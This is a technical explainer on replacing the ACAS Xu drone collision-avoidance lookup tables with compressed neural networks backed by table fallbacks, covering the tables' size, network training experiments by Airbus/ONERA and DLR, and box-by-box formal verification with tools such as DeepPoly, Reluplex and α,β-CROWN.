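# Hybrid ACAS Xu controllers: compressed neural networks backed by table or rule-based fallbacks

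## The ACAS Xu tables and why networks were proposed to replace them

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the intended successor to TCAS II, which large airliners must carry today. It is standardised as DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe. ACAS Xu looks up each situation in precomputed tables to determine when and how sharply a drone must turn to stay clear of another aircraft. The tables occupy several gigabytes, more than most certified aircraft computers can hold. Small neural networks can approximate them in about a thousandth of the space, but sometimes give a different manoeuvre. A hybrid controller uses networks for most situations and keeps a small extract of the original table for those where the networks are unreliable. Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and their partners published such a design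 in 2021, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has worked on its own versions since 2024.

### One advisory a second

The literature calls the drone carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes seven inputs and issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Clear of conflict means the drone can carry on as it was, a weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn changes it by 3 degrees a second. The family also covers vertical manoeuvres, but the hybrid controllers for ACAS Xu deal with the horizontal ones.

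The table below lists the inputs and the values that the early neural networks covered, taken from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The last column describes one encounter.

| Input | Meaning | Values covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) | 5,000 ft |
| Bearing | Angle to the intruder from the ownship's heading, counter-clockwise | −π to π radians | −0.3 (17 degrees to the right) |
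| Relative heading | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π radians | −3.14 (opposite direction) |
| Ownship speed | | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 120 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 120 ft/s |
| Time to loss of vertical separation | Seconds until height no longer keeps the aircraft apart | 0 to 100 s | 5 s |
| Previous advisory | What the system issued a second ago | The five advisories | Weak right |

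In this encounter the intruder is about a mile off, ahead and slightly to the right, flying the opposite way on a parallel track. If both aircraft flew straight, they would pass about 1,500 ft apart in some 20 seconds, but the ownship is already turning gently right, towards the intruder's track. Assuming idealised turns at constant speed, holding the weak right turn would bring the two within about 800 ft of each other, while a strong left turn would keep them about 2,500 ft apart. (Less than 500 ft, with no vertical separation, counts as a near mid-air collision.) Katz and colleagues proved that the network responsible for this situation gives strong left for every encounter in a region that includes this one. A second later, the system recalculates using the new geometry, with strong left as the previous advisory. If it ignored the previous advisory, the drone might swing left and right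 as first one turn and then the other scored better.

### How the tables came about, and how large they are

The designers of ACAS Xu model an encounter as a Markov decision process. In such a model the situation moves from one state to the next with some randomness, and the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. Near collisions carry a high cost, and alerts that disrupt the flight carry a lower one. The score of advisory *a* in state *s* then satisfies

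cost(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost of *a* in *s* + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min cost(*s′*, *a′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′* and the minimum over the advisories *a′* that the system could issue there. Dynamic programming solves this equation for every state on a grid, offline, and the solution is the lookup table. In flight the system reads off five scores and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. Some authors reverse the sign, call the score a Q-value and pick the highest, which comes to the same thing.

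*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives two reasons why the table holds all five scores and not just the winning advisory. First, sensors are imperfect, so the system uses several weighted estimates of the current state and adds up the scores across them before it chooses. Second, when there are several intruders, it has to combine the scores from each. Encounters rarely fall exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the entry of the nearest one without blending neighbouring entries. As a result, the advisory changes in steps as the aircraft move.

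Published sizes for the tables differ widely because some refer to the direct output of the dynamic programming and others to reduced versions. The direct output takes hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues describe a first reduction by a factor of 180, which drops grid points in areas where the scores vary smoothly. That leaves 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take 2.4 GB at four bytes each. Katz and colleagues and much of the later literature give this size as "over 2GB".

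The 4 GB figure belongs to a larger set of tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) use five tables that they describe as the operational logic, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 41 values of range, 39 of bearing, 39 of relative heading, 12 for each of the two speeds and 10 of time to loss of vertical separation. Each therefore has about 90 million points and takes up 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) accordingly say in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that embedding the system takes 4 GiB of memory or more.

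For comparison, Christensen and colleagues cite the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace, which have 512 MB of memory. These computers are built for airliners rather than drones and have other tasks to run, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much memory would be available. Julian and colleagues write that older avionics have no formal limit, but that a representation under 120 MB would be small enough. Ordinary modern hardware can easily hold 4 GB, but certifying any new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, which gives designers a strong reason to fit the software to hardware that is already approved. When Boniol and colleagues compared implementations on four embedded processors, they had to leave out the original tables because the tables would not fit.

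### Forty-five small networks

Engineers first tried simpler compression. One method stored blocks of identical scores only once, which was enough for the smaller tables of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, but not for ACAS Xu. Another used the left-right symmetry of the problem, but performance dropped too much before the tables were small enough. Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees, which split the grid by threshold tests. Trees of up to 100 MB still picked a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of grid points.

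A neural network replaces the stored numbers with a formula. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. This last step is called ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are close to the scores in the table, and afterwards only the weights and biases need to be stored.

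Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB. It chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the grid points, about 2.4 million out of 120 million, which was still far better than the trees. Speed was a bigger problem. One pass through the network took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, fifty times as long as a table lookup. A system that has to evaluate several state estimates for each of up to 30 intruders on old hardware would exceed its one-second limit.

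To fix this, they used a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Only one network has to run for each state estimate. In the example above, weak right and 5 seconds select the network, and the other five inputs go into it. The runtime fell to 0.97 times that of the table.

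The size of this array follows from its shape. In the version that most later work uses, each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs:

- first hidden layer: 50 neurons × (5 weights + 1 bias) = 300
- five further hidden layers: 5 × 50 × (50 + 1) = 12,750
- output layer: 5 × (50 + 1) = 255

The sum is 13,305 parameters, or 53 KB at four bytes each. Forty-five networks hold 598,725 parameters and take up about 2.4 MB. (The networks in the 2018 paper are slightly smaller, with 45 neurons a layer.)

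In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, Julian and colleagues found that the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. The difference is about 20 encounters in 10 million, so it is safer to conclude that the two performed about equally well. The networks alerted less often than the table but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

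The tables can also be compressed without networks. Boniol and colleagues encode each table as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that shares its repeated parts. This reduces each table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB with no error at any grid point. However, the diagrams store only the best-scoring advisory, not the scores, so they cannot handle encounters with several intruders.

### What a verifier does

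Even ten million simulations leave most of the input space untested. A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and determines whether the claim holds at every point in the region. This is hard because each ReLU can be either on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that, in the worst case, the work needed by every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem.

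A tiny network shows the two ways of dealing with this. It has one input *x*, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and an output that adds the two. For *x* between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 1, so a claim that it stays below 1.5 is true. A fast verifier might track only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 1. It would then bound the sum between 0 and 2 and return "unknown", because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never both positive. A slow verifier solves the cases of positive and negative *x* separately and exactly, and confirms the claim.

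Fast tools of this kind are sound but not complete, in the terms used by Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. When such a tool returns "holds", the claim is true, but when it doesn't, the claim may be true or false. Complete tools settle the question either way and can produce an input that breaks a false claim, but they are slower. Katz and colleagues needed almost 28 hours for the proof behind the strong left in the example encounter, and five of their other queries timed out. They also acknowledge that their program can't give a strict guarantee, because its floating-point arithmetic introduces rounding errors.

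### Wrong at the grid points, and between them

A table has a finite number of entries, and engineers can inspect each of them. A network returns five scores for any input, and training does not guarantee that any particular score is right. Even at the grid points, the average error rate is a poor guide, because clear of conflict fills most of the table and is easy to learn. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 published networks with their tables. The networks matched the table at 92 to 99% of points where it has clear of conflict, but at only 57 to 70% of points where it has a turn. Although the errors are concentrated where a drone has to manoeuvre, these figures probably overstate them somewhat. The tables in this comparison have ten time values and about 450 million points in all, against nine values and 120 million points for the table that Julian and colleagues describe, so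 the networks may have learned from an earlier version. The comparison also counts a weak left in place of a strong left as heavily as a missing turn.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to the encounters that could have led to them, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that only flies straight. Usually within a minute, they also found a case in which the networks steered the ownship into a near mid-air collision. In one, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, when the bearing jumped from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran did not run the original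 table through these encounters, so some of the faults may come from the table.

It is harder to define an error between the grid points. Katz and colleagues found an input at which a network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network. Julian and colleagues consider the network's smooth behaviour between points better than nearest-point lookup, and they show simulated encounters in which the network avoids a near collision that the table does not. Both positions are reasonable, and they lead to different requirements for the network.

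## Setting the table as the requirement and training networks to match it

Designers can require a network to satisfy a short list of properties, each naming a kind of encounter and the advisories acceptable there. A network that satisfies them can depart from the table without being wrong. If the designers instead require the network to match the whole table, every departure is an error. Airbus, ONERA and their partners chose to require the whole table in 2021, and DLR has since done the same.

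### The ten Reluplex properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to test their verifier, Reluplex, on the 45 networks. Each property consists of a region of encounters and a condition on the scores, where the lowest score marks the best advisory. A property holds if every input in its region meets the condition.

| | Encounter | Condition | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder beyond 55,947 ft and much slower than the ownship | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
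| 2 | Same as property 1, previous advisory a turn | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft directly ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft directly ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 ft away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
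| 6 | Intruder beyond 12,000 ft and well off to one side or behind | Clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Any encounter with 100 s to loss of vertical separation, previous advisory clear of conflict | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Intruder behind, flying roughly the same way, 100 s to loss of vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed |
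| 9 | Slow intruder 2,000 to 7,000 ft away, ahead to the right, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Intruder beyond 36,000 ft, to the left or behind | Clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

Most of these regions are tiny. Property 3, for example, also restricts the bearing to 0.06 radians either side of the nose, the relative heading to within about 0.04 radians of head-on, and both speeds to the top fifth of their ranges. Together, these limits leave about one forty-millionth of a network's input space. Only property 7 covers one network's entire input space, and Reluplex ran out of time on it. Each of the others covers at most about 0.1% of a network's inputs. Volume is a crude measure, because a wrong advisory matters far more just ahead of the drone than ten miles away. Even so, the ten properties leave almost all of the networks' behaviour open.

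A failed property doesn't show by itself whether the network or the property is at fault. Reluplex found an input that broke property 2 in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property was therefore too strict. The failure of property 8 was the disagreement with the table mentioned earlier, which simulations had already shown, so in that case the network was at fault.

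The same difficulty affects robustness. Katz and colleagues tested it at five arbitrary inputs by checking whether the advisory stayed the same within small neighbourhoods of different sizes around each input. At two of the five, the advisory changed within the larger neighbourhoods. That may be a fault, or the input may lie near a place where the advisory ought to change. Katz and colleagues concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable threshold for each input.

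### A network that has no table

Properties are the natural requirement for a network that has no table to match. Boeing's collision avoidance network learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), with a penalty for coming closer than 2,000 m to the intruder. It takes eight inputs, has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and outputs a turn rate of up to 3 degrees a second. The network had already flown in a controlled test with two small aeroplanes when engineers at Collins Aerospace analysed it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises the results and lists a serious unintended behaviour in which the ownship, at the minimum distance, does not turn away from an incoming intruder.

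The engineers looked at the moment when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 m apart and asked whether the distance is about to shrink. If both fly at the same speed, the answer depends on how far the ownship turns in the next second compared with the difference between the two headings, a linear condition that Marabou can handle. The ownship can turn at most 3 degrees in that second, so its choice matters only when the headings differ by less than 3 degrees, and the search covered only those cases. For every intruder angle that the engineers sampled between 0 and 180 degrees, Marabou found a case in which the network let the distance shrink although another turn would have prevented it.

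They also checked six typical scenarios, including a head-on approach, an overtaking intruder and an intruder far away. The network behaved as they expected in only one, where the two aircraft flew side by side in the same direction. They attributed the failures to the training, because the simulation seldom reached the critical situations. The engineers could see that these outputs were wrong without a table, which is the best argument for properties. However, they only found faults in the scenarios they thought to check.

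### Why the 2021 design copies the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues object that the ten Reluplex properties have no explicit link to the avoidance standard, and doubt that such properties are enough to certify an ACAS Xu system. They take the table as the requirement because it is part of the standard. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, published the relevant volume, *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), as an algorithm design description. It covers the module that tracks other aircraft and the module that chooses the advisory.

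Another reason to use the table as the requirement is that it gives a required advisory for every point on its grid, while a list of properties can have gaps. For ordinary aviation software, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests run. Code that no test reaches points to a missing requirement or an unintended function. Cofer notes that this method fails for neural networks because tests reach full coverage too easily. Gaps in a list of properties can therefore go unnoticed.

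Copying the table exactly would also let past simulation results carry over, because the new system would fly every simulated encounter as the table does. Those results might not hold for a system that differs at 1% of points, since one wrong turn can change the rest of the encounter. The 2021 design's requirement is slightly looser than identical advisories. Inside each box between grid values, its agreement property accepts any advisory that the table gives for that box.

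The drawback is that the network inherits the table's faults, and a manoeuvre that differs from the table's counts as an error even when it is better. As described earlier, smooth networks sometimes avoid a near collision that the table does not. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 design, states the system's intended function as the property that the intruder should not enter the ownship's envelope, and copying the table is only a means to that end.

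Some researchers start from the goal of avoiding collisions rather than from the table. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues use straight lines to approximate the regions where an advisory is safe, so that a verifier can check the networks against them. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes learning a better policy instead of compressing the table, partly because the original policy considers only one intruder at a time. This would give up the table's main advantage, which is that the authorities have already accepted it as a standard. For a project whose only aim is to save memory, the table is the better requirement. Properties remain useful as an independent check, since they can expose a fault that the network has copied from the table.

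### Training and testing on the same data

Damour and colleagues and Christensen and colleagues both train their networks on the complete table and test them on the same table. Engineers normally hold back some data to detect overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on others. Here the table already lists every required answer, so there are no unseen examples at the grid points. Damour and colleagues write that overfitting is welcome in this case.

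Each network is too small to memorise its share of the table. The table has 120 million points, or about 2.7 million for each of the 45 networks, which is 200 points (1,000 scores) per parameter. A network therefore has to rely on regularities in the table, and some errors will remain however long it is trained.

Because the test covers every grid point, the agreement is an exact count with no sampling error. For the same reason, one can legitimately train a network several times and keep the best result, which would normally overstate the agreement. Christensen and colleagues stop training once the loss on the full table has not improved for 1,000 passes through the data, only to save computing time.

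However, they overstate the testing when they write that the system has been tested on every possible scenario. It has been tested at every grid point, but it could still behave oddly between those points. Damour and colleagues address this by verifying whole boxes of inputs, and Christensen and colleagues by rounding each input to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network.

### Two jumps in the scores

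Damour and colleagues describe two features of the ACAS Xu scores that make them hard to fit. Below a range of 5,000 ft, the cost of each advisory jumps quickly from 0 to 15,000. When the previous advisory was a turn, the cost of clear of conflict also has a local offset of 4,000. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges, so it can only approximate a jump with a very steep piece. Networks fit a function more easily if it changes at a similar rate everywhere.

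A second difficulty arises at very short range, where the costs of different advisories are almost equal. Suppose that strong left costs 14,900 and strong right 15,000. If costs from 0 to 15,000 are scaled to the interval from −1 to 1, the two scores differ by only 0.013. A network that scores strong left 0.007 too high and strong right 0.007 too low will reverse their order, even though each error is less than half a percent of the full range.

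Damour and colleagues tried to overcome these problems by changing the network's shape and its training target. All their networks used ReLU and the same training procedure. One network, regular50, has the usual six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The others narrow from layer to layer. The decreasing128 network has hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and decreasing256 adds a layer of 256 at the front. They also compared regression, in which the network learns all five scores, with classification, in which it learns only which advisory has the best score.

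Regression worked better than classification, and the narrowing networks worked better than regular50. They suggest that classification did worse because shallow networks poorly represent the square boundaries between advisories, and that the narrowing networks did better because wide early layers help to represent the offsets. They did not test either explanation. They kept regular50 and decreasing128, which combine high agreement with few parameters. Based on the layer sizes, decreasing128 has 11,717 parameters, about 12% fewer than regular50.

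According to Christensen and colleagues, the selected networks agreed with the table at 95.4% of points for the regular shape and 95.8% for the narrowing one. These averages make the networks look more accurate than they are at close range, because clear of conflict makes up 95% of the table's entries above 10,000 ft but only 15% below 5,000 ft, where strong left makes up 38% and strong right 36%. Damour and colleagues therefore also measured agreement below 20,000 ft and below 500 ft, and found that it falls as the range shrinks. Boniol and colleagues similarly found that the published networks matched the table much less often where it advises a turn.

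### DLR's search for the best network

Christensen and colleagues varied the network much more systematically, but on smaller tables. They used HCAS and VCAS, open-source collision avoidance tables inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS gives the five horizontal advisories and needs 40 networks. Each network has only three inputs, because both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s, and must learn 53,792 grid points. VCAS gives nine vertical advisories and needs nine networks, each with four inputs and about 4.05 million grid points. Neither table is part of a standard, so the experiments test the method and not a certifiable system.

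The search covered these options:

- **Activation function:** ReLU, LeakyReLU (which lets a small fraction of negative values through) or GELU (a smooth curve that is common in language models)
- **Hidden layers:** 2, 3, 5 or 7
- **Neurons per layer:** 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200
- **Target:** all scores, or only the winning advisory

They trained every combination five times for each network, for up to 10,000 passes through the data, which makes 600 training runs per network and 29,400 in all. They measured the share of grid points at which the network gave the wrong advisory, since each of these points has to go into the fallback table. In their design, a less accurate network therefore needs more memory but is no less safe.

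The best results came with 3 or 5 hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons. The grid of options was coarse and did not include 4 layers. Wider networks improved the median little and varied much more between runs, and networks with 7 layers did worse. ReLU had the fewest errors, although earlier research on other tasks had favoured LeakyReLU. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the sharp steps in the table, which they think suit ReLU because it can switch neurons off completely. This is plausible, but LeakyReLU networks are also piecewise linear and can form steep steps.

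For the final systems, Christensen and colleagues chose three layers of 100 neurons for HCAS and five layers of 100 for VCAS, and kept the best of the five runs for each network. On average, the HCAS networks match the table at 99.65% of points and the VCAS networks at 97.77%. But in the search, the median share of errors was 10 to 100 times lower for VCAS than for HCAS. A few of the nine VCAS networks probably learned their part of the table badly, which lowers the average but hardly affects the median. Christensen and colleagues say that task difficulty varies more among the VCAS networks, and they expect choosing a separate shape for each network to help VCAS most.

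Christensen and colleagues attribute part of the HCAS error to the jump from 180 to −180 degrees in the two angles, where Bak and Tran found a collision under the older networks. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump, but they left this for future work.

The HCAS result provides little evidence about the full ACAS Xu table. Each HCAS network has 21,105 parameters for 53,792 table points, or one parameter for every 2.5 points, while the 45 older networks have one for every 200. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions in the standard would take about 1.2 billion points per network, and they warn that a production system would be considerably larger than theirs.

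### Scores or winning advisories

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the training target. In the DLR experiments, learning only the winning advisory reduced the median share of errors at least tenfold, particularly in small networks. This makes sense because a network that learns all the scores uses much of its capacity on advisories that never win. Learning only the winner also trains the network directly for its final task, picking the right advisory.

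Christensen and colleagues suggest that network shape explains the difference. The 2021 study tried classification only with decreasing256, a wide network designed for regression, while Christensen and colleagues used narrower networks with layers of equal width. They did not train any networks with narrowing layers, so this explanation is untested. The tables also differ. Their published comparison of the two targets uses VCAS, whose inputs include no angles, whereas Damour and colleagues used the horizontal ACAS Xu table and its two jumps. Settling the question would require training networks of both shapes on both targets, using the same table.

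Besides the error rate, a designer has to consider whether the system needs the scores. Christensen and colleagues point out that discarding them changes nothing at the grid points, because the system issues only the best-scored advisory. This holds only for a single intruder at a precisely known position. With several intruders or an uncertain position, ACAS Xu has to combine scores, and a network trained only to pick the best advisory doesn't produce them. A designer who wants to handle these encounters has to train on the scores and accept more errors, or find another way to combine the advisories.

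## Proving box by box where a network agrees with the table

A network that matches the table at 95% of its grid points can still be useful if the designers know where it goes wrong. Damour and colleagues therefore divided the space of encounters into small boxes and used neural network verifiers to try to prove, for each box, that the network never gives an advisory there that the table would not give. The safety net handles the boxes without a proof, using the matching extract of the table.

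### Boxes and the agreement property

Each box is a cell of the table's grid, bounded by two neighbouring values of each of the five inputs (range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds), so it has 32 corners. If the two speeds are held constant, the box has three dimensions and eight corners. The previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation select the network, so they stay the same throughout a check.

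Every corner is a grid point, so the table has an advisory for it. For a box *l*, decisions LUT(*l*) is the set of advisories at its corners (LUT stands for lookup table), and decisions NN(*l*) is the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in the box. The agreement property is

decisions NN(*l*) ⊆ decisions LUT(*l*).

If the table gives strong left at five corners of a box and weak left at the other three, the network may give either advisory at any point in the box, and it need not use both. The property fails if the network gives clear of conflict or a right turn at even one point. If all eight corners have strong left, the network has to give strong left at every point. Damour and colleagues found that 87% of their boxes have only one advisory.

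To prove the property, a verifier has to show that no forbidden advisory ever gets the lowest cost in the box. It can do this by finding, for each forbidden advisory, a permitted one whose cost is lower everywhere in the box. When only strong left is permitted, this means showing that the cost of strong left minus the cost of each of the other four advisories stays below zero. Each of these checks requires bounding the difference between two of the network's outputs.

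The 2021 procedure has five steps:

1. Pick one network and cut its inputs into boxes.
2. Collect the table's advisories at the corners of each box.
3. Run DeepPoly, a fast verifier that returns either "holds" or "unknown".
4. Pass each "unknown" box to a complete solver, either Reluplex or a similar tool called Planet.
5. Mark every box that still has no proof as failed.

A box has to count as a failure if the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, because neither outcome proves that the network agrees with the table there.

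### How DeepPoly bounds a network

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. DeepPoly stores lower and upper bounds on each neuron's output, both as numbers and as linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons. To bound a network output, it replaces each neuron in the output's formula with that neuron's linear expression, working backwards layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It then substitutes the limits of the box for the inputs.

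The weighted sums in a network are linear, so they cause no error in the bounds. A ReLU causes error only when the sign of its input is uncertain within the box. Otherwise, the neuron is linear throughout the box and its bounds are exact.

A small network shows the method at work. It has one input *x*, the position inside a box, which runs from −1 to 1. There are two hidden neurons and two costs:

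- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x* + 1)
- cost of left = *h*₂ + 1
- cost of right = 2*h*₁ + 0.8

Right has the lower cost at every point in the box, but a verifier that tracks only ranges cannot confirm this. It finds a cost between 1 and 3 for left and between 0.8 and 2.8 for right, and these ranges overlap.

DeepPoly does better because it keeps track of how the costs depend on *x*. The input to *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so *h*₂ is exactly *x* + 1 and the cost of left is exactly *x* + 2. The input to *h*₁ can have either sign. When such an input ranges from *l* to *u*, the tightest linear upper bound on the neuron's output rises from 0 when the input is *l* to *u* when the input is *u*. Here that bound is 0.5*x* + 0.5, so the cost of right is at most 2(0.5*x* + 0.5) + 0.8 = *x* + 1.8. When DeepPoly subtracts the two costs, *x* cancels out, which shows that the cost of right is lower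 by at least 0.2 everywhere, so the claim holds.

If the constant in the cost of right is changed from 0.8 to 2.2, left has the lower cost throughout the box, again by at least 0.2. The cost of left minus the cost of right is *x* − 2*h*₁ − 0.2, so DeepPoly now needs a lower line for *h*₁. Both 0 and *x* are good lower lines, but DeepPoly keeps only one of them, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains. With 0, its upper bound on the difference is *x* − 0.2, which reaches 0.8. With *x*, the bound is −*x* − 0.2, which also reaches 0.8. Neither bound rules out a positive difference, so DeepPoly returns "unknown" although the claim is true.

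A complete solver splits the problem into cases. For negative *x*, *h*₁ is 0 and the difference is *x* − 0.2. For positive *x*, *h*₁ equals *x* and the difference is −*x* − 0.2. The difference is at most −0.2 in both cases. Small boxes leave fewer neurons uncertain, so the solver has fewer cases to solve.

DeepPoly's bound was 1.0 too high in this example, so the proof would have succeeded if the two costs had been more than 1.0 apart. Damour and colleagues likewise found that, in the ACAS Xu networks, DeepPoly quickly proved boxes where the costs are far apart and failed where they are close together. The slow solvers mainly had to handle the regions where ACAS Xu tells the drone to turn.

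### The 2021 run

Damour and colleagues checked one slice of the input space, with the time to loss of vertical separation set to 0 and the speeds fixed at 438 ft/s (about 260 knots) for the ownship and 414 ft/s (about 245 knots) for the intruder. This left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. The grid that Boniol and colleagues describe would have 5 × 40 × 38 × 38 = 288,800 such boxes across the five previous advisories, so the 304,000 probably cover five networks.

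| Networks | DeepPoly | Reluplex and Planet | Failed boxes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Katz and colleagues | 14 min | 63 h | about 41,000 (13%) |
| regular50 | 15 min | 48 h | about 170 (0.06%) |
| decreasing128 | 16 min | 56 h | about 170 (0.06%) |

DeepPoly took about 3 milliseconds per box. The complete solvers took more than 99% of the total time, although they ran only on the boxes that DeepPoly could not resolve.

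The last column is calculated from the memory set aside for failed boxes (974 kB, 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB), at 24 bytes per box. The two small figures look doubtful because Damour and colleagues also write that the failed boxes take up an order of magnitude less memory than the networks, which need about 2.4 MB. That fits a few hundred kilobytes much better than four. If 4.1 kB should be 410 kB, regular50 failed in about 17,000 boxes, or 5.6%, and retraining more than halved the number of failures rather than nearly eliminating them.

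### From 304,000 boxes to all of them

The paper counts 36.784 million five-dimensional boxes in total. It writes this as "36,784.10⁶" with a French decimal comma, which an English reader would take for 36.8 billion. The grid confirms the smaller number, since each speed has 12 grid values and therefore 11 intervals, and 304,000 × 11 × 11 is 36,784,000.

Covering all speeds would take 121 times as long, or about 30 hours for DeepPoly and 240 to 320 days for the complete solvers. That is for only one time to loss of vertical separation. The published networks use nine such values, which makes 331 million boxes, and the complete solvers would need six to eight years to check them. These estimates assume the same computer and equally difficult boxes at all speeds. Each box is a separate problem, so a hundred such computers could do the work in about a month.

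Two years later, Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reported runs on both the slice and the full set of 36.8 million boxes. The networks' names appear to refer to how they were trained.

| Networks | Fixed speeds: time | Fixed speeds: boxes proved | All speeds: time | All speeds: boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 days | 84% | more than a year | |
| Adversarial | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
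| Corner | 32 hours | 90% | more than a month | |
| Deellip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

Multiplying the fixed-speed times by 121 gives 86 days for the adversarial networks and 2.2 days for the deellip ones. The actual times were 29 days and 3 days, so these estimates are of the right order of magnitude.

Training evidently has a large effect on how long the proof takes. Deellip is probably short for deel-lip, a software library for networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. A verifier can tightly bound the outputs of such a network even over a fairly large box. With Deellip, verification finished about 280 times faster than with the published networks and proved more boxes. The adversarial networks, which probably saw deliberately difficult inputs during training, had slightly more boxes proved than Deellip, but verifying them took much longer.

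The best result on the slice leaves about 18,000 boxes unproved. If regular50's memory figure were a hundred times too small, its count would be 17,000 instead of 170. That would be close to the best result, which is another reason to distrust the count of 170. Over all speeds, the adversarial networks leave 2.4 million boxes unproved and the deellip networks leave 2.6 million.

### What newer verifiers change

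Reluplex and Planet date from 2017, and complete verifiers have improved considerably since then. One of the best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024). It starts from bounds much like DeepPoly's. The α part improves them by adjusting the linear bounds to fit the claim, and the β part by accounting for splits, in which the tool assumes that a neuron is on or off.

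In the toy network, DeepPoly had to choose either 0 or *x* as the lower line for *h*₁, and both failed. The α part can use any line between them, such as 0.5*x*, which is valid because max(0, *x*) is never less than 0.5*x*. With that line, the difference between the costs is at most *x* − 2(0.5*x*) − 0.2 = −0.2, which proves the claim without any splitting.

A third technique, splitting the input region, matters more for ACAS Xu. The networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the region into smaller pieces until each is easy to verify. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example in the MATLAB documentation, uses settings that split the inputs this way and handle up to 1,000 pieces at once. PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues develop at CEA, the French atomic energy commission, can do the same. It multiplies the width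 of each input's range by the input's estimated influence on the outputs, cuts the input with the largest result and repeats the analysis on the parts. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so splitting them this way would take far too many cuts.

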